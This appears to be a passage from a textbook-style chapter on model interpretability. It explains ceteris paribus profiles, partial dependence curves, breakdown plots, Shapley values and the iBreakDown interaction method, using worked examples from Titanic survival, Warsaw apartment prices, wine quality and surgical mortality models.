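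Ceteris paribus profiles from a single model can also differ between passengers. Ernest Crease was 19 and travelled in third class, and his predicted chance of survival is poor at any age beyond childhood. Elizabeth Eustis was 54 and travelled in first class, and her predicted chance is high at every age. Age is therefore important to the model's prediction for him but barely affects its prediction for her.

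A pair of profiles can also help explain the gap of 0.176 between the forest's predictions for Johnny D and Henry. The analyst sets Henry's age to 8 and checks whether his prediction is close to Johnny D's 0.422. If it is, age alone is enough to account for the gap. Setting Johnny D's age to 47 is a separate test, which can give a different result if age interacts with fare or port.

### Centred, derivative and two-feature curves

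Curves that start at different heights are hard to compare by eye. Goldstein and colleagues solve this by subtracting from each curve its own value at a common reference point z*:

centred h(z) = h(z) − h(z*)

All the curves then meet at zero, and each shows the change from the prediction at z*. Goldstein and colleagues find that the smallest or largest observed value is the easiest reference point to interpret. If Henry's age profiles are centred at age zero, the difference in level between the forest and the logistic regression disappears and only the difference in shape remains. The centred plot doesn't show the predictions themselves, so a curve that falls from 0.9 to 0.7 looks the same as one that falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

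A derivative curve plots the slope of h at each value of z, which makes it easier to see where the model is sensitive. Curves that differ only in height have identical derivatives. A forest's profile is a step function and has no useful slope, so Goldstein and colleagues' software smooths each profile before differentiating it. The amount of smoothing affects the height and width of every peak, so a forest's derivative curve depends partly on the smoother. Both kinds of curve are most useful for many cases at once, where differences in shape reveal interactions.

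A two-feature profile changes two features, j and k, together:

h(z, w) = f(x with feature j set to z and feature k set to w)

The result is a surface, which an analyst can draw as a heat map. If one feature has only a few categories, a separate curve for each category is easier to read. For example, an analyst could draw Henry's age profile once as a man and once as a woman. Biecek and Baniecki, in *Effects and Importances of Model Ingredients*, document a function for these surfaces that uses up to 101 values of each feature by default, so one surface can require up to 10,201 predictions. The Titanic model has 21 pairs of features, which is manageable, but a model with 100 features has 4,950.

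### Two flat curves can hide a large effect

*Ceteris-paribus Oscillations* discusses the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂, where both features range from 0 to 1. For a case at (0, 1), the profile for x₁ is h(z) = z × 1 = z, which rises from 0 to 1. The profile for x₂ is flat, since h(z) = 0 × z = 0. For this case, x₁ looks decisive and x₂ looks useless, even though they play identical roles in the model.

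At (0, 0), both profiles are flat because changing either feature leaves the other at zero. Yet changing both to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, the largest possible change. Each feature has an oscillation score of zero, so both would rank last, where an analyst is least likely to look. A two-feature profile would reveal this effect but miss a similar one that requires changing three features.

The part of the model that one-feature profiles miss grows quickly with the number of features. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) notes that a profile can give a complete picture of a model with one input and a good local picture with two, but is far less informative with many. Andrea Saltelli, who studies how models respond to their inputs, calculates that changing ten factors one at a time leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations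 unexplored. If each factor starts at 0 and can move between −1 and 1, the possible combinations form a cube, and one-at-a-time changes stay within a ball of radius 1 inside it. In ten dimensions that ball fills only 0.25% of the cube, and in seven it fills 3.7%. These figures don't apply exactly to Henry, who isn't at the centre of the data and has three categorical features, but his seven profiles also cover only a tiny part of the combinations the forest can take as input.

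### Why a profile is unsafe as advice

Kuźba and colleagues suggest these profiles for a bank client who wants to raise a low credit score. European law may encourage this use. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell such a person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. A ceteris paribus profile shows this for only one item of data at a time, which can make it badly misleading.

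Suppose a lender approves applicants whose predicted probability of repayment is above 0.5. One applicant has an income of £25,000 and debts of £8,000, and the model gives these predictions:

| | Debts of £8,000 | Debts of £4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £25,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Income of £35,000 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Her income profile follows the left-hand column and her debt profile follows the top row, and both stay at 0.30. A higher income and lower debts together would get her the loan, but an adviser with only these two curves would tell her that neither would help.

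The opposite mistake is also possible. Another applicant's profile may rise to 0.80 at an income of £35,000, so she changes jobs to earn that much. Her time with her current employer drops from six years to zero, and if the model uses that feature too, the lender may refuse her again. The profile correctly showed how the prediction would change if only her income rose, but she could not raise her income without also changing her time with her employer. The lender may also have retrained the model by the time she reapplies.

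To give safer advice, the lender starts with changes the applicant could realistically make, enters them all into her record along with their likely side effects, and runs the model on the updated record. The result still predicts only the model's decision, and only while the lender keeps the same model and cut-off.

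## Drawing and reading a partial dependence profile

Henry's age profile applies only to Henry. To see how the forest's predictions depend on age across everyone aboard, an analyst can average the age profiles of all 2,207 people. The result is the partial dependence (PD) profile for age.

### Definition and a calculation by hand

Friedman defined partial dependence at a value z as the expected prediction when the chosen feature equals z and the other features vary as they do in the population:

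PD(z) = E[ f(z, R) ]

R stands for all the other features, drawn together from their joint distribution. For the age curve, each draw takes the sex, class, fare and remaining features of one person, so first-class tickets still tend to come with high fares. Setting the age to z in every draw removes only the link between age and these features.

Nobody knows the true distribution of R, so the analyst substitutes the reference data and gives each of the n rows a weight of 1/n. With the chosen feature set to z, the prediction for row i is the height at z of that person's ceteris paribus profile, hᵢ. The estimate is therefore the mean of the profiles:

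PD(z) ≈ [h₁(z) + h₂(z) + … + hₙ(z)] / n

In a small invented example of the arithmetic, a model uses only sex and age, and it predicts a survival probability of 0.80 for girls, 0.70 for women, 0.50 for boys and 0.10 for men. The reference data contain four people.

| Person | Real age | Real prediction | Prediction at age 8 | Prediction at age 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
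| Ben | 40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Carl | 40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Dora | 40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Average | | 0.425 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The last two averages are the PD values, 0.65 at age 8 and 0.40 at age 40, so the curve falls by 0.25. The individual predictions fall by 0.10 for Anna and Dora and by 0.40 for Ben and Carl.

### Two cases in which the curve has exactly the right shape

Friedman identified two kinds of model for which this averaging does not distort a feature's effect. In the first, the model is additive in the feature, which means that its output is a function g of that feature plus some function q of all the others:

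f(z, R) = g(z) + q(R)

The other features may interact with one another inside q in any way. Person i's profile is then g(z) + qᵢ, where qᵢ is a fixed number for that person, and the mean of the profiles is

PD(z) = g(z) + mean of the qᵢ

The second term is the same at every z, so the PD curve is g moved up or down by a constant.

In the second kind of model, the feature's function multiplies the rest: f(z, R) = g(z) × q(R). Each profile is g(z) × qᵢ, and g(z) is a common factor in the average:

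PD(z) = g(z) × mean of the qᵢ

The curve is now g multiplied by a constant. A multiplicative model contains interactions, because the same change in z changes the prediction more for a person with a large qᵢ. The ratio between the predictions at two values of z is the same for everybody. If the PD curve is twice as high at age 8 as at age 40, each person's prediction is also twice as high, whether it goes from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.4 to 0.8.

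Both proofs hold however the features are correlated, but they depend on the output scale. A logistic regression without interactions is additive in log-odds, so its PD curve recovers g if the analyst averages log-odds, but generally not if they average probabilities.

The same proofs work if z stands for two or more features at once. Friedman therefore recommended plotting features together when they interact strongly with each other. The standard test function that Heiß and colleagues used in their simulations is a good illustration:

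f(x) = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅

Separate PD curves recover the parts for x₃, x₄ and x₅. The sine term requires a two-feature surface for x₁ and x₂.

### What the curve gives for other models

A single PD curve for x₁ in this function is still a correct average, but it can have a shape that few cases share. Each feature in the test function is uniform between 0 and 1, and averaging the sine term over x₂ gives

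PD(x₁) = 10 [1 − cos(πx₁)] / (πx₁) + constant

Without the constant, the partial dependence profile rises to about 7.2 near x₁ = 0.74 and then falls to 6.4 at x₁ = 1. For a case with x₂ = 0.5, the sine term keeps rising and reaches 10 at x₁ = 1. For a case with x₂ = 1, it peaks at x₁ = 0.5 and returns to zero at x₁ = 1.

The average also depends on who is in the reference data. In *Model Interpretation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018) show that for the model x₁² + x₁x₂, the PD curve of x₁ is x₁² + μ₂x₁, where μ₂ is the mean of x₂. The curve is lowest at x₁ = −1 if x₂ averages 2, and at x₁ = +1 if x₂ averages −2. Two hospitals running the same model on their own patients could therefore find the lowest average prediction at different values of x₁.

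The change in the PD curve between two values is the mean of the individual changes. So for any model, if the curve falls by 0.25, at least one person's prediction falls by 0.25 or more, and if every individual profile rises, the PD curve rises too. But some people's predictions can fall even when the curve rises or stays flat.

### The average among people who really have the value

A PD curve is easy to mistake for a simpler plot that groups the cases by their actual value of a feature and averages the predictions in each group. In the four-person example, the simpler plot shows 0.80 at age 8, which is Anna's prediction, and 0.30 at age 40, which is the mean for Ben, Carl and Dora. This fall of 0.50 is twice that in the PD curve. The only child in the data is a girl, so the simpler plot mixes the effect of being a child with the effect of being female.

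Friedman considered this alternative and objected that it reflects associations between the features as well as the model's use of the plotted feature. Liu and colleagues calculate the difference for the model x₁ + x₂ with jointly normal features. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the PD curve for x₁ has a slope of 1, the model's own coefficient, while the simpler plot has a slope of 1.9. If the model were just x₂, the PD curve for x₁ would be flat, but the simpler plot would still have a slope of 0.9. The two curves coincide when the plotted feature is independent of all the others.

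Liu and colleagues follow a common but confusing usage in which the simpler plot is called a "marginal plot", although PD is the one that averages over the marginal distribution of the other features. Checking which rows enter the average at each point is safer than relying on the names. On the Titanic list, the average prediction among people with a fare of zero comes largely from the crew. The PD value at zero averages predictions for everyone, including first-class passengers whose fares the software has set to zero. This separates the effect of fare from the effect of being crew, but it relies on the forest's output for first-class passengers who paid nothing.

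### Age on the Titanic and construction year in Warsaw

*Partial-dependence Profiles* plots the forest's age profiles for 25 randomly chosen people, with their mean beside them. Most of the profiles fall substantially between the ages of 2 and 18, as the mean does, but five at the top of the plot have a shape that the mean doesn't capture. The forest therefore seems to usually give a small child a much better chance than an otherwise identical 18-year-old. The mean doesn't show where the drop occurs for any particular person. Henry's profile, for example, is much higher only below about age 13.

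The height of the curve at age 5 is the average prediction for 2,207 hypothetical five-year-olds, many of them with crew jobs, so it is not an estimate of how the children aboard fared.

The chapter's second example is a regression problem, in which a random forest predicts the price per square metre of apartments in Warsaw. The PD calculation is the same as for a classifier, but the vertical axis shows a price. The curve for construction year is U-shaped, with the highest predictions for very old and very new buildings. Nearly all of the 100 individual profiles in the plot are also U-shaped, so the average represents them well.

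A linear regression fitted to the same data cannot reproduce the U, because it allows only a straight line for each feature. If the two arms of a U are about equally high, the best straight line through it is nearly flat, and the analyst may conclude that construction year hardly matters. We know the forest is right about the general shape because the data are simulated, and their creators built in a lower price for apartments from the rapid construction after the Second World War, when materials were poor.

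### Comparing PD profiles from different models

As the apartment example shows, a flexible model's curve can have a bend that a simple model cannot reproduce. The analyst can then add the bend to the simple model, for instance with a squared term for construction year, and check whether its predictions improve on new data. If they do, the simple model may be good enough to use.

The comparison can also reveal a weakness in the flexible model. For an apartment's floor area, both models' profiles are roughly straight lines, but the linear regression's is steeper. Random forests tend to shrink predictions towards the average, and the chapter concludes that the forest seems to underestimate the effect of floor area.

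The same thing probably happens with age in the Titanic data. In the chapter's comparison, the forest and the logistic regression both give younger people a better chance of survival, but the forest's curve is flatter, and the gap between the curves is widest at the youngest ages. Some of the difference in height comes from the forest's lower baseline rather than from age, and centring the curves removes most of it.

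Shrinkage is often worst at the edges of the data. A tree bases its prediction for a one-year-old on the training cases that pass the same tests. These may include children of five or ten, and nobody is younger than a newborn to balance them. A forest's curve is flat past the last value at which any tree splits, while a linear regression continues its line indefinitely. Support vector machines have a different weakness at the edges, where the chapter describes their predictions as more variable.

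A plateau at the end of a curve is therefore ambiguous. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, plot a random forest's predictions of heart disease against ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise that can indicate a poor blood supply. The average predicted risk climbs steeply beyond 2 mm and levels off at about 0.7 beyond 3 mm. The risk may really stop rising there, or the forest may have had too few patients with severe ST depression to find further splits. A count of the patients beyond 3 mm would help to tell which. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that the curves broadly match what cardiologists would expect, but warn that this does not make the model clinically valid, especially as they held back no data for testing.

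Agreement between models is harder to interpret than disagreement. *Partial-dependence Profiles* calls it reassuring when a flexible model and a rigid one have similar curves, because the flexible one has probably not overfitted that feature. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out errors that the models share. Two models that are too rigid will both miss a U-shaped relationship. Models trained on the same cases also share any chance patterns in the sample and any missing features. None of the Titanic models has data on where a person's cabin was, however closely their curves for class may agree.

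Simulations by Heiß and colleagues suggest how large a shared error can be. For one of two strongly correlated features, with 10,000 cases and averaging over held-out data, the typical bias was 0.447 for overfitted XGBoost and 0.344 for carefully tuned XGBoost. It was only 0.022 for a tuned generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, partly because the true function had exactly that form. These figures do not show the direction of the errors, but two versions of one algorithm are likely to err in similar ways, so an analyst who compared only the two XGBoost curves could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation. Agreement is stronger evidence when the models work very differently, but even then the analyst should check the curve against outcomes.

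### A medical classifier from 2026

King, Joachim and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing preoperative planning technology in total joint arthroplasty*, trained an XGBoost classifier on 43 features known before surgery to predict death within a year of a hip or knee replacement. They used records of 234,252 patients, of whom 1,344 (0.574%) died. Given one random patient who died and one who survived, the model gives the higher risk to the one who died about 76% of the time.

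The PD curve for age is the steepest:

| Age set for every patient | Average predicted risk of death |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.374% |
| 70 | 0.455% |
| 75 | 0.685% |
| 80 | 0.930% |
| 85 | 1.908% |

The average risk is about five times as high at 85 as at 60, and more than half of the increase comes in the last five years. The curve for body mass index is U-shaped, like the one for construction year. Predicted risk is 0.871% at an index of 20 or below, reaches its minimum of 0.428% at 25.9, and lies between 0.514% and 0.666% from 30 to 45. A model with a straight line for body mass index would have missed the high risk among thin patients.

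King and colleagues also read clinical thresholds from the curves. They mark a risk of 0.767%, a cut-off chosen to balance missed deaths against false alarms. The curves cross it at age 79, at 1.5 mg/dL of creatinine (a sign of poor kidney function), and at 10.6 g/dL of haemoglobin. They suggest that older patients beyond one of the laboratory thresholds should generally have further treatment before surgery, though they describe the values as markers of limited reserve, not strict limits.

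This is more than a PD curve can support. The crossing at 1.5 mg/dL means that the average prediction reaches the cut-off when every patient's creatinine is set to 1.5. A healthy 55-year-old with that value may be far below the cut-off, and a frail 88-year-old may be above it at any creatinine level. The cut-off also varied across the five rounds of cross-validation, with a standard deviation of 0.275 percentage points. Lowering it by one standard deviation would move the crossing age from 79 to about 71, and raising it by one would move the crossing age past 80. A doctor who wants one patient's risk can enter that patient's details in the online calculator that King and colleagues provide, though they say the model still needs testing on independent data before clinics adopt it.

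### Using the curve to train a model

Analysts normally draw a PD curve after training. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, published in July, make it part of the training instead. Their method suits problems in which experts already know the general shape of an effect, such as the roughly logarithmic growth of concrete's strength with age. The neural network minimises a combined error:

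total error = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × curve error

The curve error is the mean squared gap between the network's PD curve and the expected curve, and has a weight λ between 0 and 1. The experts need to supply only the form of the expected curve, which for concrete is a·log(age) + b. Training then alternates between adjusting the network and adjusting a and b.

All the experiments are regression problems, mostly with very small training sets. The constrained networks generally predicted better than unconstrained ones and needed less data. In one simulated problem, constrained networks trained on 50 cases had about the same error as an unconstrained network trained on 300, or lower. The benefit shrank as the amount of training data grew, and it was slight where the true effect was a straight line that the unconstrained network could learn.

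The largest gains came outside the range of the training data. Claes and colleagues trained networks on concrete no more than 15 days old and tested them on 706 older samples. The ordinary networks did badly, but networks constrained at evenly spaced ages across the full range did nearly as well as networks trained on concrete of all ages. Applying the constraint only at the ages in the training data gave little or no lasting benefit. The pattern was the same for networks that predicted the acidity of lakes and rivers from alkalinity and other measurements.

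Training takes longer because the software repeatedly recomputes the PD curve. Moderately wrong expected shapes still helped, but a badly wrong one would presumably do harm. A PD plot of the finished network also loses much of its value as evidence, since it may show a logarithmic curve only because the analyst specified one. The constraint applies only to the average, so the curves for individual cases can still have other shapes. Claes and colleagues propose constraining the individual curves as a next step.

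## Drawing and reading a breakdown plot

A breakdown plot averages predictions over the rows of a dataset, as a partial dependence profile does. However, it fixes the features one after another, keeping the earlier ones fixed, and takes their values from the case the analyst wants to explain. After the last feature is fixed, every row is a copy of that case, so the average is the model's prediction for that case.

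### The algorithm

The calculation for one case has four steps:

1. Run the model on the reference data and average the predictions. The result is the baseline.
2. Overwrite the first feature with the case's value in every row, run the model again and take the new average.
3. Record the change in the average as that feature's contribution.
4. Keep the overwritten column and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next feature, until none is left.

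Computing the breakdown for the Titanic forest takes eight runs over 2,207 rows, or about 17,700 predictions. The result is usually a waterfall chart, in which each feature has a horizontal bar that starts where the previous bar ended.

Let v(S) stand for the average prediction when the features in the set S have the case's values in every row and the other features keep their own. With nothing fixed, v is the baseline. With all p features fixed, it is f(x*), the prediction for the case x*. The contributions add up as follows:

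[v(1) − baseline] + [v(1, 2) − v(1)] + … + [f(x*) − v(1, …, p−1)] = f(x*) − baseline

When the bars are summed, every intermediate average is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last values remain. This holds for any model and any order of the features. Checking that the bars add up to the prediction is therefore a good test of the software, but it doesn't show that the prediction has been divided sensibly among the features.

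### The linear case

In a linear model, each contribution has a simple formula. The model is

f(x) = c + β₁x₁ + … + β_p x_p

and its average over the reference data contains the term β_j × mean_j for every feature j that still varies. Fixing feature j replaces this term with β_j × x*_j and leaves the rest of the average alone. The change is

contribution of j = β_j × (x*_j − mean_j)

The formula contains no other feature, so the order doesn't matter. Correlation between the features doesn't matter either, because the software overwrites the column in every row.

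Staniak and Biecek explain why the formula subtracts the mean. Suppose a model of apartment prices has a coefficient of 2 for construction year, and the average building dates from 1965. A building from 1990 gets a contribution of 2 × 25 = 50. Without subtracting the mean, the contribution would be 2 × 1990 = 3,980, which mostly reflects where the calendar starts. Changing the variable's units doesn't affect its contribution, because the coefficient changes to compensate.

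The same argument applies to any additive model, where the contribution of feature j is g_j(x*_j) minus the average of g_j over the reference data. A logistic regression without interactions is additive only on the log-odds scale.

### Johnny D's prediction, step by step

R4DS's *Example* gives the full calculation for Johnny D, the eight-year-old in first class:

| Feature fixed in every row | Average prediction | Contribution |
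|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.235 | |
| Age = 8 | 0.505 | +0.270 |
| Class = first | 0.591 | +0.086 |
| Fare = £72 | 0.544 | −0.046 |
| Gender = male | 0.461 | −0.083 |
| Port = Southampton | 0.458 | −0.003 |
| Siblings or spouses aboard = 0 | 0.452 | −0.006 |
| Parents or children aboard = 0 | 0.422 | −0.030 |

His age and class add 0.355 to the baseline, and his other five values subtract 0.169. In this breakdown, the forest predicts a better chance for him than average mainly because he is a child.

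Each bar shows the effect of a value compared with the mixture of values in the reference data, so its length depends partly on how common that value is. Most people aboard were male, so setting gender to "male" leaves 78% of the rows unchanged. When gender is the only feature fixed, this lowers the average prediction from 0.235 to 0.110. The whole fall comes from the 22% of rows that belong to women, whose predictions drop by about 0.56 on average. A girl with Johnny D's other features would probably have a much longer gender bar, even though the model and its use of gender are the same.

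Likewise, the tiny bar for Southampton could mean that the forest doesn't use the port, or that it does, but Southampton's effect is middling among the ports. The breakdown plot alone doesn't show which.

The fare bar is more surprising because it lowers Johnny D's prediction, even though £72 was expensive by the standards of the whole ship. By this step every row already has a first-class ticket, and the average first-class fare was about £89. The step therefore compares £72 with the other fares after the class step has already included the effect of having an expensive ticket.

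The last bar has a similar explanation. Having no parents or children aboard was common, and fixing this value alone lowers the average by only 0.003. At the end of Johnny D's breakdown, however, every row describes an eight-year-old boy, so the same value means that he is travelling without a parent, and fixing it lowers the average by 0.030.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Setting everyone's class to "first" raises the predictions for many people in the lower classes, but it can lower them for deck crew, whose predictions in this forest are high. Staniak and Biecek therefore also draw the distribution of all predictions at each step, with thin lines that follow each row from one step to the next. If many lines cross, the bar is a poor guide to how fixing the feature changes individual predictions.

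### Why the order matters

Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, give an example in which a contribution changes sign. They use a simpler Titanic forest, with only age, sex and class as features, and explain its prediction for a two-year-old boy in second class. The forest gives him a 0.964 probability of survival. These are two breakdowns of that prediction, both of which start with sex:

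| Order | Sex | Class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, class, age | −0.19 | −0.07 | +0.81 |
| Sex, age, class | −0.19 | +0.48 | +0.27 |

When the software fixes class before age, most of the rows still describe adults. Second class lowers this forest's prediction for adult men, so the average falls. When the software fixes class after age, every row describes a two-year-old boy, for whom second class raises the prediction a lot. Both figures are correct, but they measure the effect of second class on different groups of hypothetical passengers.

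The same pattern exists in the historical records. *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, a textbook chapter, counts the survivors among the males aboard. These are observed survival rates, with no model involved:

| | Boys, 16 or under | Men, over 16 | All males |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second class | 11 of 12 (91.7%) | 13 of 166 (7.8%) | 24 of 178 (13.5%) |
| All others | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 306 of 1,469 (20.8%) | 328 of 1,538 (21.3%) |
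| Total | 33 of 81 (40.7%) | 319 of 1,635 (19.5%) | 352 of 1,716 (20.5%) |

We can get from the overall rate of 20.5% to the 91.7% rate for second-class boys by starting with class. The rate falls by 7.0 points to 13.5%, and being a boy then adds 78.2 points. If we start with age instead, being a boy adds 20.2 points and second class adds another 51.0.

If the two effects were additive, second-class boys would have a survival rate of 20.5 − 7.0 + 20.2 = 33.7%. Their actual rate was 91.7%, so the interaction is the remaining 58.0 points. The online chapter misprints 91.7 as 90.7 and so gets 57. There were only 12 boys in second class, so one more death would have reduced the interaction by several points.

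The contribution of class changes by 58.0 points between the two orders, and so does the contribution of age. This follows from the definition of the interaction between features i and j:

I(i, j) = v(i, j) − v(i) − v(j) + baseline

Rearranging gives [v(i, j) − v(i)] − [v(j) − baseline] = I(i, j). The left-hand side is the contribution of j when it comes after i minus its contribution when it comes first. Swapping the first two features in a breakdown therefore leaves their contributions unchanged only if their interaction is zero. The same rule applies later in the breakdown, with the earlier features already fixed.

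Johnny D's plot also depends on the order. The chapter lists the forest's average prediction for each pair of his features, which is enough to work out what his first-class ticket contributes in several positions:

| Features fixed before class | Contribution of "first class" |
|---|---|
| None | +0.185 |
| Age | +0.086 |
| Fare | −0.045 |
| Age and fare | +0.060 |

His fare adds 0.143 if it comes first, but takes away 0.087 after class and 0.021 after age. Seven features can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and a standard breakdown plot shows one of them.

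### Putting the largest effects first

Most software calculates how far each feature moves the average prediction when it is the only one fixed, then computes the breakdown in order from the largest change to the smallest, ignoring sign. The order in Johnny D's table follows from his separate effects, which are +0.270 for age, +0.185 for class, +0.143 for fare, −0.125 for gender, −0.011 for port, +0.008 for siblings or spouses and −0.003 for parents or children.

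The rule makes plots reproducible and puts the features most likely to interest a reader at the top. It also takes only about two runs over the reference data per feature. But there is no special reason to treat the resulting division as the correct one. Johnny D's fare and gender have similar scores, so a slightly different set of reference cases could swap their order and change both bars. A feature that matters only in combination with another may have no effect by itself, in which case the rule places it near the end.

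The original breakDown package used greedy searches, which choose the next feature at each step. The step-up version starts from the baseline and picks the feature that moves the average prediction furthest from the baseline. The step-down version starts from the case's prediction and releases features one at a time, beginning with the one whose release changes it least.

Staniak and Biecek apply both to a support vector machine that rates the quality of red wine. One wine has a predicted quality of 5.032, below the baseline of 5.613. In the step-up plot, alcohol comes first with −0.318, followed by volatile acidity with −0.193. Citric acid has the third-largest contribution, +0.144, but comes last because it moves the average back towards the baseline. A reader who looked only at the top few bars would miss the largest positive contribution. Sorting by absolute size avoids this problem.

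In the wine example, the reference data included the wine's real quality score, which the model does not use as an input, and the software gave it a contribution of exactly 0.000. This is a useful check, because a column that the model ignores always gets zero, whatever the order of the variables.

### Averaging over every order

Another solution is to compute each feature's contribution for every possible order of the features and take the mean. This mean is the feature's Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, in which players share their team's winnings. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built SHAP, a general framework for explaining models, around Shapley values.

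Averaging over all p! orders sounds hopeless for more than a few features, but many orders give a feature the same contribution. What feature j contributes depends only on which features come before it, not on how they are arranged. If the set S has s features, they can stand in s! different orders before j, and the remaining features can stand in (p − s − 1)! orders after it. The average is therefore

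Shapley value of j = sum over all S without j of [s! (p − s − 1)! / p!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

This is the standard formula from game theory. The contributions add up to f(x*) − baseline in every order, so their averages do too.

The formula also divides each interaction equally among its features. An interaction among k features enters the breakdown only when the last of them is fixed. In a random order, each feature is equally likely to be last, so each receives 1/k of the interaction on average. In the table of male survivors, class and age each receive 29.0 of the 58.0 interaction points. The Shapley value of second class is −7.0 + 29.0 = +22.0 points, and that of being a boy is 20.2 + 29.0 = +49.2. They add up to 71.2, the difference between 91.7% and 20.5%.

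Neither order gives second class a contribution of 22 points. The average hides that second-class men fared badly and second-class boys very well, which a reader might most want to know. For the two-year-old in the simpler forest, Gosiewska and Biecek report Shapley values of +0.41 for age, +0.24 for class and −0.09 for sex. These values also do not show that second class can lower a prediction.

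Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive way to divide a prediction among features that has certain desirable properties. One is that the contributions add up to the prediction. Another is consistency: if the model changes so that adding a feature to any set of other features contributes at least as much as before, that feature's value doesn't fall. This is a good reason to use Shapley values if the explanation must have one number per feature, but it doesn't show that one number per feature is enough.

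Staniak and Biecek prefer a single well-chosen order, which they consider easier to interpret and faster to compute. In their results for the wine, sulphates contribute −0.07 in the breakdown but have a Shapley value of −0.19. The contribution of fixed acidity changes from +0.02 to −0.04, while those of citric acid and pH barely change.

Computing exact Shapley values requires v for every set of features. The Titanic forest has only 2⁷ = 128 such sets, which is few enough to compute easily, but a model with 30 features has more than a billion. Software therefore often averages over a random sample of orders. The iBreakDown help page *Explanation Level Uncertainty of Sequential Variable Attribution* gives a default of 25 orders, which can be too few. If a feature's contribution is equally likely to be −7 or +51 points, its standard deviation is 29 points, and an average over 25 orders has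 a standard error of 5.8 points.

### Bars for the spread over orders

The sampled orders also show how much each contribution varies. Gosiewska and Biecek compute 100 breakdowns of one prediction, each in a random order, and add two error bars to every feature. The thin bar covers the full range of the feature's contributions, and the thick bar covers the middle half. A wide bar means the feature is part of an interaction, so its contribution in any one order is unreliable.

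These bars are not confidence intervals, though they look like them. The model, the case and the reference data stay fixed, so more data would not shrink the bars. The bars also don't include the variation between models trained on different samples.

The thick bar can fail to show an interaction. Suppose a model raises its prediction only when all seven conditions hold, and hardly any reference cases meet even one of them. A feature then has a noticeable contribution only if it comes last, which happens in one seventh of the orders, so the middle half of its contributions will all be close to zero. The thin bar should show the effect if the sample includes an order in which the feature comes last. With iBreakDown's default of ten orders for this plot, the chance that a given feature never comes last is (6/7)¹⁰, or about 21%.

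### Merging pairs that interact

Gosiewska and Biecek propose giving strongly interacting features a shared bar. Their algorithm, iBreakDown, has four steps:

1. Calculate the effect of each feature when it is the only one fixed.
2. Calculate the effect of each pair, and subtract the two separate effects to get the pair's interaction.
3. Rank all the features and pairs together by the absolute size of these scores. Go down the list, accepting a feature or pair only if none of its members has already been accepted.
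4. Compute a breakdown in the resulting order, fixing both members of an accepted pair at once.

For Johnny D, age has the highest score, 0.270, so it comes first. The pair of fare and class comes next. Class alone raises the average prediction by 0.185 and fare alone by 0.143, but together they raise it by only 0.098. The interaction is 0.098 − 0.185 − 0.143 = −0.230, or −0.231 when calculated from unrounded values. Each value alone is a sign of wealth, but according to the chapter, a £72 fare combined with a first-class ticket indicates a cheaper version of first class.

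The algorithm accepts the pair and then skips class and fare as separate features. It also skips the pair of fare and age, although R4DS's *Realistic Example Using Titanic Dataset* calculates an interaction of 0.249 − 0.143 − 0.270 = −0.164 for them, because both features are already in use. Gender, port, siblings or spouses, and parents or children follow separately. The new plot has these bars:

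| Feature or pair | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Age = 8 | +0.270 |
| Fare = £72 and class = first | +0.039 |
| Gender = male | −0.083 |
| Port = Southampton | −0.003 |
| Siblings or spouses aboard = 0 | −0.006 |
| Parents or children aboard = 0 | −0.030 |

One bar of +0.039 replaces the ordinary breakdown's bars of +0.086 for class and −0.046 for fare, and the rest of the plot is the same. Merging the bars stops the reader from taking the negative fare bar to mean that expensive tickets lower the forest's prediction. But the merged bar combines two effects and an interaction, and the reader can't tell from +0.039 whether these parts are small, or large with opposite signs. Gosiewska and Biecek acknowledge this and would like a version that shows the parts separately.

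Merging does not remove the dependence on order either. The pair of fare and class adds 0.098 when it comes first and 0.039 when it comes after age, because age interacts with both features. The method merges features only in pairs, and each feature can be in only one pair. Gosiewska and Biecek point out that it could be extended to larger groups, though this would take more computation. Even with pairs alone, the number of scores grows quickly, from 28 for seven features to 5,050 for a hundred. The algorithm also has no significance test, so in a small data set it can merge two features whose apparent interaction is due to chance.

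Henry's plot has different bars in a different order. His class adds 0.185, gender subtracts 0.124, port and fare together add 0.107, and age subtracts 0.125. The number of siblings or spouses subtracts 0.032 and the number of parents or children subtracts 0.001, which brings the total to his prediction of 0.246. The merged bar for port and fare shows that the forest uses the port, even though Johnny D's bar for Southampton is tiny.

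The two plots don't show that a first-class ticket helps Henry more than Johnny D, because class comes first in Henry's plot but after age in Johnny D's ordinary breakdown. If class came first for both, its contribution would be exactly +0.185 for each, since the calculation would use only their class. The order should be the same for both people when comparing them, and the package allows users to set it.

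Adding up the bars by hand is a useful check when a model has more than two classes. ModelOriented's *local interactions*, a help page from the group that publishes iBreakDown, includes a random forest that predicts whether an employee will be fired, promoted or neither. The printed baselines for the three classes are 0.846, 0.990 and 0.990, although average class probabilities must add up to 1. For promotion, the baseline and contributions add up to 0.778, but the printed prediction is 0.004.

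These numbers come from an error in the source code of the package iBreakDown (*Model Agnostic Sequential Variable Attributions with Interactions*). For each class, the function should take one column of the table of predictions, but when the model returns a matrix, it takes a single entry. So the supposed baselines are three different employees' probabilities of being fired. The Titanic examples are unaffected because their prediction function returns one probability per person.

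### How often iBreakDown finds interactions

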